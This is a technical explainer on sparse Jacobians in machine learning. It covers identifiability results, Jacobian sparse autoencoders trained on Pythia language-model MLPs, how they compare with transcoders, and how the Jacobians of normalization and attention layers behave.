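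The same conditions allow partial recovery of the factors. Given two groups of observed variables, such as the pixels of two objects, the theorem guarantees that the factors affecting both groups can be separated from those affecting only one. Factors within each of these sets may remain mixed. If enough groups share factors in different ways, each factor ends up in its own set.

The resulting requirement, which *Diverse Dictionary Learning* calls sufficient diversity, is weaker than structural sparsity. For example, let x₁ depend on all three factors, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃. Structural sparsity fails because every variable that depends on s₂ also depends on s₃. But s₂ is the only factor that affects x₁ and not x₃, s₁ is the only one that affects x₁ and not x₂, and s₃ is the only one that affects both x₂ and x₃. So all three factors meet the diversity requirement, even though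 seven of the nine possible dependencies are present.

The experiments used VAEs and 10,000 samples from random nonlinear functions. The table gives the average correlation between true and recovered factors.

| Dimension | Fully dense data | Diverse data, no penalty | Diverse data, L1 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

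The Jacobian penalty improved recovery by 0.11 to 0.15, but the structure of the data made a larger difference. The Hessian penalty, which discourages latents from changing each other's effects, achieved similar scores of 0.83, 0.84 and 0.78 without requiring a sparse Jacobian.

The gains on images were smaller. Zheng and colleagues added the L1 penalty to three kinds of image generator and tested each on three datasets with known factors. A standard measure of how cleanly latents match factors rose in eight of the nine cases. The largest gain was from 0.484 to 0.575, for a VAE on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Each method was run only three times, and every gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the unpenalized model's scores.

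### When the true function is dense

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* emphasizes that the true function need not be sparse, because sparsity is only a preference during fitting. This is correct under the theorem's assumptions, which again rule out cancellation. In practice, a dense function is likely to have sparser alternatives that use cancellation. In the example with seven edges, the Darmois construction needs at most six edges.

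This theorem, unlike the earlier one, doesn't require the factors to be independent, so an even sparser model can fit the data. When there are as many factors as observed variables, a model can use the observed variables themselves as its factors. It then fits the data perfectly, and each row of its Jacobian has a single nonzero entry. Minimizing only the number of edges would select this model, which recovers none of the hidden factors. The VAEs in the experiments are partly protected from this because their training loss pushes the latents toward independent normal distributions.

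If every factor affects every observed variable, even the diversity requirement fails. In Zheng, Ng and Zhang's example, microphones placed close together in a safari park each pick up almost every animal. A dense function can also be simple. Many parallel rays of sunlight affect a shadow's angle in nearly the same way, so one rule describes them all, even though the Jacobian has a nonzero entry for every ray.

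In such cases, a sparsity penalty can fail without any visible sign. In the earlier example with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂, it produces a perfectly sparse Jacobian for the wrong factors. Other assumptions, such as orthogonal columns in the Jacobian, may suit dense functions better. According to Zheng, Ng and Zhang, however, nobody had proved by 2022 that orthogonality alone makes the factors identifiable.

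### Translation and forecasting with observed inputs

The problem is easier when the inputs are observed. In the image-translation problem studied by Shrestha and colleagues, the learner has many examples of each kind of image but doesn't know which ones belong together. Matching the two distributions is not enough to find the right pairs. If a pixel's brightness were normally distributed with mean μ, replacing each value x with 2μ − x would alter every image but leave the distribution unchanged.

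The result comes from treating the source image as the hidden factors and applying the structural-sparsity theorem to the translation function. Each translated pixel is then correct except for a possible relabelling of the source pixels and an invertible change to each value. Because the source distribution is known, at most two smooth changes to each value fit it, one increasing and one decreasing. This leaves finitely many candidates, and a single correctly paired example rules out all the wrong ones with probability one. For instance, a decreasing change that preserves a distribution leaves only one value fixed, so a random example will almost surely rule it out.

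The experiment on rotated digits supports the combination of sparsity and pairing. The table shows the average error per pixel.

| Training | Translation error |
| --- | --- |
| Distribution matching | 0.50 |
| With sparsity penalty | 0.63 |
| With one paired example | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.20 |

Rotation suits the theorem unusually well because it only moves pixels. To translate outlines into photographs of rotated shoes, Shrestha and colleagues used ten pairs, which gave a perceptual error of 0.32, compared with 0.40 for one pair. They attribute the need for more pairs partly to a Jacobian that is only approximately sparse and partly to imperfect optimization.

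A Jacobian penalty can also be applied to forecasting. One time series Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the remaining series provide. If a network predicts all the series from their past values, an L1 penalty on its Jacobian favours forecasts that use few inputs, and the nonzero entries suggest a graph of these relationships.

Strongly correlated inputs still cause ambiguity here, even though there are no hidden factors to rotate. If two series a and b are always equal, the forecasts a, b and (a + b)/2 are identical on the data. Their Jacobians also have the same L1 norm, so the penalty does not determine which series gets the edge. Even an unambiguous edge shows only that one series helps predict another, which could be due to an unmeasured common cause.

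### From exact zeros to small entries

The theorems rely on counting exact zeros over all possible inputs, in a model that matches the true distribution perfectly. Training instead reduces the average size of the Jacobian entries at a finite sample of points, and leaves many entries small but not zero. Someone has to choose a cutoff to draw a graph, and the theorems do not provide one.

A model can also rescale a latent without changing the information it carries, as an untied contractive autoencoder can, and this could push all of that latent's edges below a fixed cutoff. VAEs limit this rescaling by keeping the latents close to a standard scale, but a fair cutoff still has to account for how much each latent varies.

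Rare dependencies are also hard to detect. Suppose that a factor affects a pixel in one image out of 10,000, with a derivative of 1. This dependency belongs to the support, but it adds only 0.0001 to the average L1 norm. A small sample may contain no such image, and then neither the training loss nor a later inspection of the Jacobian will reveal the dependency.

The theorems also make assumptions about how the data were generated. These assumptions matter for language models, where *Diverse Dictionary Learning* proposes Jacobian sparsity as a principled alternative to the usual sparse autoencoders. Its theorem requires that different factor values always produce different data, and that every combination of factor values has positive density. The latents of a sparse autoencoder usually outnumber the input's dimensions, and most of them are exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't directly justify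 reading a Jacobian between such latents as the model's true dependency graph. Experiments have to justify that reading.

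## Jacobian sparse autoencoders in language models

Farnik and colleagues presented the main experiments on sparse Jacobians in language models at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They call their pair of SAEs, one on each side of an MLP, a Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE). Training adjusts only the two autoencoders and leaves the language model's weights fixed, so training with the penalty amounts to searching for coordinates in which the MLP's existing computation has few edges.

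### The case for few edges

The comparison of Python functions with 5 and 32,000 arguments also applies to an MLP. Suppose an SAE on the MLP's output has a latent for negative contractions such as "didn't", and an SAE on its input has 32,000 latents, each with a clear meaning. To explain how the MLP computes the contraction latent, we might still have to describe what each of the 32,000 input latents does. TopK helps only a little, because although only 32 input latents are active for each token, the set of 32 changes from one token to the next.

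*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2025 post that announced the method, argues that nobody can understand a model whose connections are not sparse. If each part depends on thousands of others in every set of coordinates, even a much more capable AI could only produce an equally tangled explanation. The post therefore treats the JSAE partly as a test of whether sparse connections exist. The argument holds only for functions that have no shorter description, a condition the post accepts, so it does not cover dense but simple functions like the shadow example in the previous section.

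Farnik and colleagues also wanted a method that doesn't start from a particular task. Earlier methods for tracing circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, require example prompts and a measure of success, then discard the connections that aren't needed for the task. Nobody can list every task a language model performs, so a JSAE is trained on general text instead.

### From input latents to output latents

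Let x be the MLP's input at one token and y = f(x) its output. The input SAE encodes x as a sparse vector of latents sₓ, and its decoder dₓ turns them into a reconstruction x̂. The output SAE has an encoder e_y, which turns y into latents s_y, and a decoder that produces a reconstruction ŷ. Both SAEs keep k active latents per token. The function whose Jacobian should be sparse is

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ dₓ ∘ τₖ,

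which applies, from right to left, TopK (written τₖ), the input decoder, the MLP and the output encoder. The loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where MSE is the mean squared error and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. At most k² entries can be nonzero, so the last term is λ times the average absolute value over those k² entries. Dividing by k² stops the penalty from growing merely because more latents are active. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary, independent SAEs.

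Because sₓ already has at most k nonzero latents, the TopK step at the start of f_s doesn't change the function's value, but it does change its derivative. Without this step, a slight increase in any inactive input latent would alter x̂, so all 32,000 columns of the Jacobian could contain nonzero entries. The step makes the columns for inactive input latents zero, just as the TopK inside the output encoder makes the rows for inactive output latents zero.

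With 32,768 latents on each side and k = 32, this reduces the Jacobian from about a billion entries per token to 1,024, and its memory from 4.3 gigabytes to 4 kilobytes.

### The active Jacobian

The MLPs in these experiments have the plain two-layer form

z = W₁x̂ + b₁, y = W₂φ(z) + b₂,

where φ is the GELU, the smooth relative of the ReLU. To find how active input latent j affects active output latent i, we can follow a small change through the steps of f_s:

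1. Raising input latent j moves x̂ along that latent's decoder direction vⱼ.
2. The first weight matrix turns this into a change W₁vⱼ in the sums z.
3. Each hidden unit multiplies its share of the change by the slope of the GELU at its current sum.
4. The second weight matrix W₂ turns the changes in the hidden units into a change in y.
5. Output latent i responds according to the dot product of that change with its encoder row uᵢ.

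Let V be the matrix with the k active decoder directions as its columns, U the matrix with the k active encoder rows, and D the diagonal matrix of GELU slopes. By the chain rule,

J_active = U W₂ D W₁ V.

This is the formula J = W₂DW₁ from the toy network in the first section, with a change of coordinates on each side. Evaluating it takes only three matrix multiplications: U times W₂, W₁ times V, and the product of those two results. The diagonal matrix just rescales rows. Automatic differentiation would give the same block but would need k backward passes per token.

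A single entry of the block is a sum over hidden units:

Jᵢⱼ = Σₗ (uᵢ · bₗ) φ′(zₗ) (aₗ · vⱼ),

where aₗ contains the weights into hidden unit l and bₗ the weights out of it. Each term is one path from input latent j through one hidden unit to output latent i. An MLP in Pythia-410m, the largest model in the experiments, has 4,096 hidden units and so 4,096 paths per entry. The penalty applies to their sum, so an entry can be near zero because every path is weak or because strong paths cancel.

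### A worked case with k = 2

Here is a small MLP, with ReLUs and no offsets to keep the arithmetic simple:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂), h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₄, y₂ = h₁ + h₃ − h₄

Suppose each SAE has four latents and keeps two active. At the input (1, 3), let the active input latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations 1 and 3. The sums inside the ReLUs are 4, 1, 3 and −2, so the first three hidden units have slope 1 and the fourth has slope 0. The output is (5, 7). Let the active output latents have activations equal to y₁ and y₂.

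U and V are then identity matrices, and the other factors are:

- W₁V has rows (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).
- D turns the last of these rows into zeros.
- UW₂ has rows (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, −1).

Their product is the active Jacobian, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The full Jacobian between the latents has 16 entries, and the other 12 are zero because they involve an inactive latent. The penalty is λ(2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5λ.

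In another pair of SAEs, the active latents on both sides have the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The input activations are 2.83 and 1.41, the output activations are 8.49 and 1.41, and both reconstructions are again exact. The active Jacobian now has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty falls to λ. At this token, both pairs have two active latents on each side and no reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the Jacobian term.

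One of the new zeros comes from cancellation. The paths from the second input latent to the first output latent contribute −0.5 through h₂ and +0.5 through h₃, so the edge is absent in these coordinates even though both hidden units respond to the input latent and affect the output latent.

### Training on the true MLP output

In their first design, Farnik and colleagues fed the reconstruction x̂ through the MLP and trained the output SAE on the result, f(x̂). Training was unstable because each change to the input SAE changed the output SAE's training data. Early on, when x̂ was still meaningless, the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from. The Jacobian term then passed this instability back to the input SAE.

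They switched to training the output SAE on f(x), the MLP's output for the real activation. This was more stable, and they consider it more faithful to the language model because both SAEs learn from activations that occur in the model.

With this change, f_s(sₓ) equals the output latents s_y only if the input reconstruction is good enough, because f_s still takes latents as input and so passes through x̂. The part of x that the input SAE fails to reconstruct can also influence the output latents, but no edge represents that influence.

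### Setup and cost

The experiments used three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each pair of SAEs used k = 32 and was trained on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Most SAEs had 32 or 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. For Pythia-410m, a factor of 64 gives 65,536 latents per SAE. The strength of the Jacobian penalty rose from zero over the first 5% of training.

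Farnik and colleagues rescaled each latent's decoder direction to length 1 after every training step. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by rescaling an SAE's encoder and decoder in opposite directions, as it can in an untied contractive autoencoder.

According to the announcement, the team tried about a dozen sparsity penalties. SCAD, a penalty that stops growing once an entry is large, seemed slightly better than the L1 norm, but they kept the L1 norm for simplicity. The announcement also describes TopK as convenient because the active block has the same size for every token. If the number of active latents varied, the code would have to handle blocks of different sizes and would need a rule for weighting the penalty across tokens.

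Farnik and colleagues compared training times by training ten JSAE pairs and ten single SAEs on Pythia-70m for 100 million tokens each, using an RTX 3090 graphics card. A pair took 72 minutes on average and a single SAE took 33. This is the doubling of training time that Zheng and colleagues cite. Most of the increase comes from training two autoencoders, since two single SAEs would take 66 minutes and a pair takes only about 9% longer than that. The penalty itself may add somewhat more than 9%, because a pair saves time by running the language model only once to supply both SAEs with activations.

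### Fewer large entries

The method does not produce exact zeros between active latents, so Farnik and colleagues counted the entries whose absolute values exceed small thresholds. Over 10 million tokens at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, JSAEs had far fewer large entries than ordinary pairs of SAEs, and the same was true in the smaller models. A penalty that only shrank every entry would also lower these counts, so that possibility has to be tested separately. A different method, described in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, makes the connections exactly sparse, so drawing the graph does not require a threshold.

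Published statistics show that the remaining entries are uneven. For each pair of latents active together at least once in 10,000 web documents, Farnik and colleagues averaged the entry's absolute value over the tokens where it was nonzero.

| Model and layer | Average entry, median pair | Average entry, mean over pairs | Nonzero entries, median pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 | 3 |
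| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 | 2 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 6 |

In Pythia-410m, the strongest pairs reach entries of about 0.4, roughly 600 times the median. The graph is hard to read because half of the pairs in Pythia-410m had a nonzero entry at six tokens or fewer (last column), which leaves little evidence about what most of the edges do.

### The trade-off with reconstruction

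A larger λ makes the Jacobian sparser but eventually makes the autoencoders worse. Farnik and colleagues measured each SAE's quality by its reconstruction error and by its effect on the language model. To measure that effect, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compared the resulting rise in the language model's loss with the rise from setting the activations to zero.

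At small values of λ, the SAEs performed about as well as ordinary ones. Above λ = 1, every measure got worse. At some values in between, the Jacobian was much sparser and the language model's loss was only slightly worse. The best value was about 0.5 for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and about 1 for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. With λ = 1 at every layer, the middle layers generally did worse than the early and late ones, so Farnik and colleagues suspect that λ needs to be tuned separately for each layer.

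As λ rose, the output SAE's reconstructions got worse, while the input SAE's hardly changed. Farnik and colleagues do not establish why, but the formula for the active Jacobian suggests one possible explanation. The input decoder directions have fixed length, so the penalty can turn them but not shrink them, and the input encoder does not appear in the formula. The rows of the output encoder do appear, and the penalty can shrink them because their length is not fixed. Shrinking a row by 10% makes every entry in that row of the Jacobian 10% smaller, but it also tends to make the output latent too weak to reconstruct y properly.

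The imbalance also affects how to read the main trade-off curve, which averages the language-model scores of the two SAEs. If one SAE is nearly unharmed, the average shows only about half of the harm to the other. The output SAE's own scores are therefore a better guide for someone who wants to use the output latents.

### Interpretability scores

Farnik and colleagues used an automatic test to check whether the latents were still understandable. A language model receives the passages where a latent is most active and writes an explanation of the latent. A scoring model then receives other passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts, from the explanation alone, whether the latent is active on those tokens. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs had very similar scores at all odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m and at every layer of Pythia-70m. According to the announcement, JSAEs may even score slightly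 higher, but the difference may not be statistically significant.

The near-equal scores suggest that the penalty does not make individual latents harder to describe. They are weaker evidence that the latents reflect what the language model has learned, because ordinary SAEs score about as well on transformers with random weights, as Farnik and colleagues note. The Jacobian, however, was sparser in trained models than in random ones. The test also covers only the latents, which are the nodes of the graph, so an edge between two well-explained latents may still be hard to explain.

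### Strongly linked pairs

To examine the edges, Farnik and colleagues then ranked pairs of latents by their average absolute Jacobian entry, took the top 32, and published examples for five pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410m.

The clearest pair is input latent 24720 and output latent 33709. Both are active on tokens such as "didn", "isn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" that completes the contraction. In the passage "I didn't ask for them. I didn't see them", the Jacobian entry peaks at 0.40, the input latent at 19.4 and the output latent at 6.2. If the link is close to linear, as Farnik and colleagues find for most pairs, the input latent contributes up to 0.40 × 19.4, or about 7.7. That is enough to account for all of the output latent's activation, which other influences reduce slightly.

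Another pair shows that an input latent can contribute little to an output latent even when the Jacobian entry between them is large. A large entry means that the output latent would respond strongly if the input latent changed. Input latent 314 is weakly active on the word "there" and strongly active on verbs such as "may" and "would" that follow it. Output latent 31729 is active on both. In a passage containing "there was nothing else", the entry peaks at 0.33 and the output latent at 4.7, but the input latent never exceeds 0.57. By the same linear estimate, the input latent contributes at most 0.19, or 4% of the output latent's peak.

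Farnik and colleagues are cautious about such examples. They expected the size of a Jacobian entry to correlate with the activations of its two latents, but in a sample of 10,000 tokens on Pythia-70m most of the correlations were only about 0.1. The passages that best illustrate a pair of latents therefore depend on whether we rank them by the entry, the input latent or the output latent. Farnik and colleagues found the pairs generally interpretable but call the problem of interpreting them properly "very subtle and complex".

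The examples also provide little evidence about how an MLP combines different concepts. In four of the five pairs, both latents seem to be active on the same kind of token: contractions, the prefix "non-", parts of German names, or words about food service. In these pairs, the MLP may mostly be passing on or strengthening a concept already in its input. A simpler method might find these pairs too. One commenter on the announcement reported that matching each output latent with the most similar input latent is a good baseline.

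### Transcoders

The main alternative for interpreting MLPs is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed for tracing circuits. A transcoder is a second MLP that learns to imitate the first. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

and its loss is ‖f(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. It has many more hidden units than the original MLP, and the L1 term keeps most of them at zero for any one token. Researchers call these hidden units features. Each has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output.

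Transcoders and JSAEs make different parts of the computation sparse. A transcoder has a sparse hidden layer between the MLP's ordinary dense input and a dense output. A JSAE represents the input and output with sparse latents and leaves the original hidden layer unchanged, so a single edge between an input latent and an output latent may combine thousands of paths through hidden units. Farnik and colleagues say a transcoder feature indicates that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, whereas a JSAE shows which few input latents went into a given output latent.

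Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that stay the same for every input. The edges between two SAEs vary because the slopes in D depend on the token. If an experiment on one sentence shows that an input latent for Polish surnames activates some output latent, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Transcoders have fixed connections between features in different layers. An active feature adds its activation times its decoder direction d to the running sum of vectors that later layers read. A feature in a later layer takes the dot product of that sum with its own encoder direction e. The direct contribution of the first feature to the second, before the ReLU, is therefore

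(activation of the first feature) × (d · e).

Only the first factor depends on the text, since the second comes from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same idea to the vocabulary of GPT-2 small and found that the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one early feature included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without reading any example sentences, they could infer that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

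They also compared features by hand at the layer of Pythia-410m that Farnik and colleagues later used. Without knowing which method each feature came from, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE latents to be interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either method.

### Imitation and the true mechanism

A drawback of the fixed connections is that they belong to the transcoder, not the MLP it imitates. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how the two can differ. The original function takes the absolute value of each input separately, so its Jacobian is diagonal. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, but made 5% of them copies of a single point with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this point and produces the whole output. One active feature incurs a smaller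 sparsity penalty than three, but the transcoder's Jacobian at that point links inputs and outputs that are unrelated in the original function.

Olah proposes another Jacobian penalty as a remedy, the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Random projections can estimate it with little compute. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorized feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly rotated. Olah warns that adding barely active features with large gradients could artificially lower the penalty, much as gradient masking can hide a classifier's gradients from an attacker.

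The mismatch is large in real transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, measuring alignment as the cosine similarity between the transcoder's and the MLP's Jacobians, each flattened into a vector. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, so even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only about 9% of the squared Frobenius norm of the MLP's.

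Nearly all of that alignment came from features that closely copy a single hidden unit of the original MLP. These features alone gave an alignment of about 0.3, and the others alone gave about 0.05. Keeping only the most active hidden units of the original MLP, with no training, matched the Jacobian at least as well in the late layers. A perfect match may not be the right goal. Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to include many small effects that arise only because features share hidden units, and a good explanation could leave those out.

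A JSAE avoids this problem because the formula for its edges contains the MLP's own weights. It can still mislead if the latents are poor coordinates, or if the input SAE leaves out something that matters. Its graph may also vary between training runs, because its edges connect SAE features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski cite evidence that SAEs with different random starting weights disagree on most of their features.

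Farnik and colleagues argue that the two methods address different questions, and that a meaningful numerical comparison would require much better automatic tests of circuits. A commenter on the announcement replied that both methods are meant to find interpretable circuits and asked to see how the circuits differ. Another wanted a clear improvement on some measure of interpretability or a compelling example, and the post's author agreed that this would strengthen the case. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) compared JSAEs with ordinary SAEs in a very small language model by measuring the effect of cutting edges, which doesn't depend on judging explanations, and found an overall advantage of 8.5% for JSAEs.

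## Attention, normalization and gated layers

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs only on plain MLPs of the kind used in GPT-2, one layer at a time. A transformer layer also contains attention, normalization and skip connections, and most recent language models use gated MLPs. We can write down the Jacobian of each of these parts. For normalization and gated MLPs, computing the entries between active latents takes little more computation than for a plain MLP. Attention is harder because it connects every position to many others, and because its derivatives can be close to zero where a token matters most.

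### Memory for a stored Jacobian

Fillingham and colleagues estimate how much memory a full Jacobian needs for different kinds of function. Their estimates are for GPT-2 Small, with n = 1,024 positions and activation vectors of d = 768 numbers.

| Function | Entries to store | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling and shifting each entry | d | 4 kB |
| Linear map | d² | 4 MB |
| Elementwise nonlinearity, such as GELU | nd | 3 MB |
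| LayerNorm | nd² | 768 MB |
| Self-attention | n²d² | 2.25 TB |

An elementwise function has one nonzero derivative per entry. LayerNorm, the standard normalization step, mixes the entries of a vector but treats each position separately, so its Jacobian has one d × d block per position. In attention, any output entry at one position may depend on any input entry at another.

The LayerNorm figure seems too low. There are nd², or 604 million, entries, which take 2.4 gigabytes at the 4 bytes per entry used for the attention figure. But an MLP also mixes entries within each position, so its full Jacobian is as large as LayerNorm's, and the closed form for JSAEs doesn't require building it.

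### Normalization and the skip connection

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Fillingham and colleagues considered its Jacobian too expensive to compute during training. They replaced LayerNorm with an elementwise function called DynamicTanh,

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

where α, γ and β are learned parameters and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. They then fine-tuned their model, a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters, to work with the replacement.

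The Jacobian of DynamicTanh is a diagonal matrix, H. In a transformer, a skip connection also adds the MLP's input to its output, so the whole block computes x + MLP(DyT(x)). With V for the active decoder directions, U for the active encoder rows and D for the GELU slopes, as in the plain MLP formula, the Jacobian between active latents is

J_active = U(I + W₂DW₁H)V.

The identity matrix I represents the skip connection and contributes UV, the dot products between encoder rows and decoder directions. A concept that passes through the block unchanged therefore has an edge, with an entry near 1 if both SAEs represent the concept in the same way. An L1 penalty includes this edge even though the MLP does nothing to the concept. Fillingham and colleagues derive the formula, but they report JSAE results only for the MLP alone.

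LayerNorm can stay in the model if we apply its Jacobian without storing it. Let r be the normalized vector, before the learned scaling and shifting. A small change v to the input changes the mean by the average of v's entries, and it changes σ by (r·v)/d. The quotient rule then gives

J_LN = (1/σ)(I − **11**ᵀ/d − rrᵀ/d),

where **1** is a vector of ones. This is a scaled identity minus two rank-one matrices, and the learned scaling just multiplies its rows by γ. For the input (3, 1, −1, −3), σ is 2.24, and the derivatives with respect to the first entry are 0.13, −0.18, −0.04 and 0.09. All four outputs respond, whereas with DynamicTanh only the first would.

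Applying this matrix to a decoder direction v requires only the average of v's entries, the dot product r·v and a few vector operations. With k = 32 active latents, the results take 98 kilobytes per token, compared with 2.4 megabytes for the stored matrix. The next step of the closed form, multiplying by W₁, produces four times as many numbers. A JSAE on a plain MLP already has to store those, so memory is not a good reason to remove LayerNorm.

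Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides its input x by the root mean square of x's entries without subtracting their mean. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) write the Jacobian of RMSNorm as a projection that removes any change along x, divided by the root mean square of x. This Jacobian has only one rank-one term and is even easier to apply than LayerNorm's.

Normalization adds many weak edges. Suppose that 32 perpendicular latents are equally active and one of them increases slightly. The vector gets longer, so RMSNorm divides everything by a larger number, which lowers every latent's normalized value by 1/32 of the increase. Each latent therefore affects all the others a little, which an L1 penalty would discourage but could not entirely prevent.

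### The value path and the score path

An attention head's output at a given position is a weighted sum of value vectors. Let wₛ be the value vector at position s. The score eₛ is the dot product of the current position's query with the key at s, divided by a constant. The softmax of the scores gives the weights pₛ, and the output is

o = Σₛ pₛwₛ.

By the product rule, a small change to the inputs changes the output by

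δo = Σₛ pₛ δwₛ + Σₛ wₛ δpₛ.

The first sum is the value path, in which the head's attention weights stay fixed while the values at the attended positions change. The second is the score path, in which the attention weights shift between positions.

The derivative of pₛ with respect to its own score is pₛ(1 − pₛ), and with respect to another score eᵣ it is −pₛpᵣ. Substituting these into the second sum gives

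Σₛ wₛ δpₛ = Σₛ pₛ(wₛ − o) δeₛ.

Raising the score at s therefore pulls the output towards the value vector at s. The pull is weak if the position has little weight, or if its value vector is already close to the output. The score depends on the query and the key, so an upstream latent can affect the output through a value, a key or a query. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) derives the same three terms for a whole sequence.

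### A billion possible edges

Suppose we train one SAE on the input of an attention layer and another on its output. With k active latents at each of n positions, each side has kn active latents, so there are k²n² possible edges between them. For k = 32 and n = 1,024, this is 1.07 billion edges, or 4.3 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. The causal mask in language models prevents positions from attending to later ones, which reduces the number to about 537 million. An MLP has only about a million possible edges for the same text, because it processes each position separately.

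These numbers are large but far below 2.25 terabytes, and a program could sum the absolute values in blocks without storing them all. For each head and pair of positions, the entries are a product of two thin matrices, one from the output encoder and one from the input decoder. By a rough count for GPT-2 Small, computing all the entries takes about three times as many multiplications as the plain MLP formula for the same text. The main problem is that doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs.

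Some properties of the attention Jacobian can be computed without storing the matrix. For example, Castin et al. and Jaca et al. both find its largest singular value by alternating forward and reverse passes. This value measures the greatest possible sensitivity, but not the number of edges.

### Saturated attention

An attention head is saturated when nearly all of its attention goes to one position. Suppose it gives weight 0.99 to a token with value 10 and weight 0.01 to a token with value 0, so its output is 9.9. The slope of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the slope of the output is ten times that, 0.099. The table shows what happens when we lower the first token's score.

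| Decrease in score | New weight | True output | First-order estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

Removing the token brings the output to 0. A Jacobian penalty would register the score as almost irrelevant, although the score determines which token the head attends to. The value path doesn't have this problem, because its slope of 0.99 correctly predicts that setting the token's value to zero will lower the output by 9.9.

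The same failure appears in attribution patching, a way of estimating which parts of a model cause a behaviour. Activation patching, the more direct method, replaces one internal activation with its value from a different prompt and runs the rest of the model again. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient, so it can estimate the effects of all the components from two forward passes and one backward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Pythia-12B and found many keys and queries that had large effects but low estimates. Many of these could also change an attention weight by a large amount, which suggests that saturation caused the low estimates.

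To fix this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only after the softmax. In the example, decreasing the score by 9.2 changes the first weight by −0.98. Multiplying this by the value of 10 gives the correct change of −9.8. Correcting all the keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of failure, in which a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the total look far too small. They reduced this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. A Jacobian penalty that spans several layers would be vulnerable to the same cancellation. Even with these failures, attribution patching found important components more efficiently than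 the other fast methods they tested.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of attribution patching's error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the nonlinearity next to the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They add a second-order term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass.

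Their finding matters most for penalties that span several layers, since the two SAEs around a single attention layer have little network between them. A second-order term only partly corrects for saturation. For the score decrease of 9.2, it lowers the estimated output from 9.0 to 4.9, but the true output is 0.1. Zhang and Wang recommend splitting such large changes into smaller steps.

Saturation may not be typical. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Jaca and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when one token gets all the weight. The entropy was between 40% and 80% of its maximum across heads and layers, so the score path was generally active. These figures are averages, so a head could still be saturated for individual tokens.

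### Frozen attention patterns

Another approach is to hold the attention weights at the values they had on a given text. This removes the score path and makes each head a fixed linear map from value vectors to outputs. If we also hold the normalization factors fixed, everything between one MLP's output and a later MLP's input is linear.

Attribution graphs, which trace how transcoder features influence each other across layers, rely on a frozen network. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an edge as the product of a feature's decoder vector, the Jacobian of the frozen network and a later feature's encoder vector. Because the frozen network is linear between the two features, the derivative correctly predicts the effect of even a large change.

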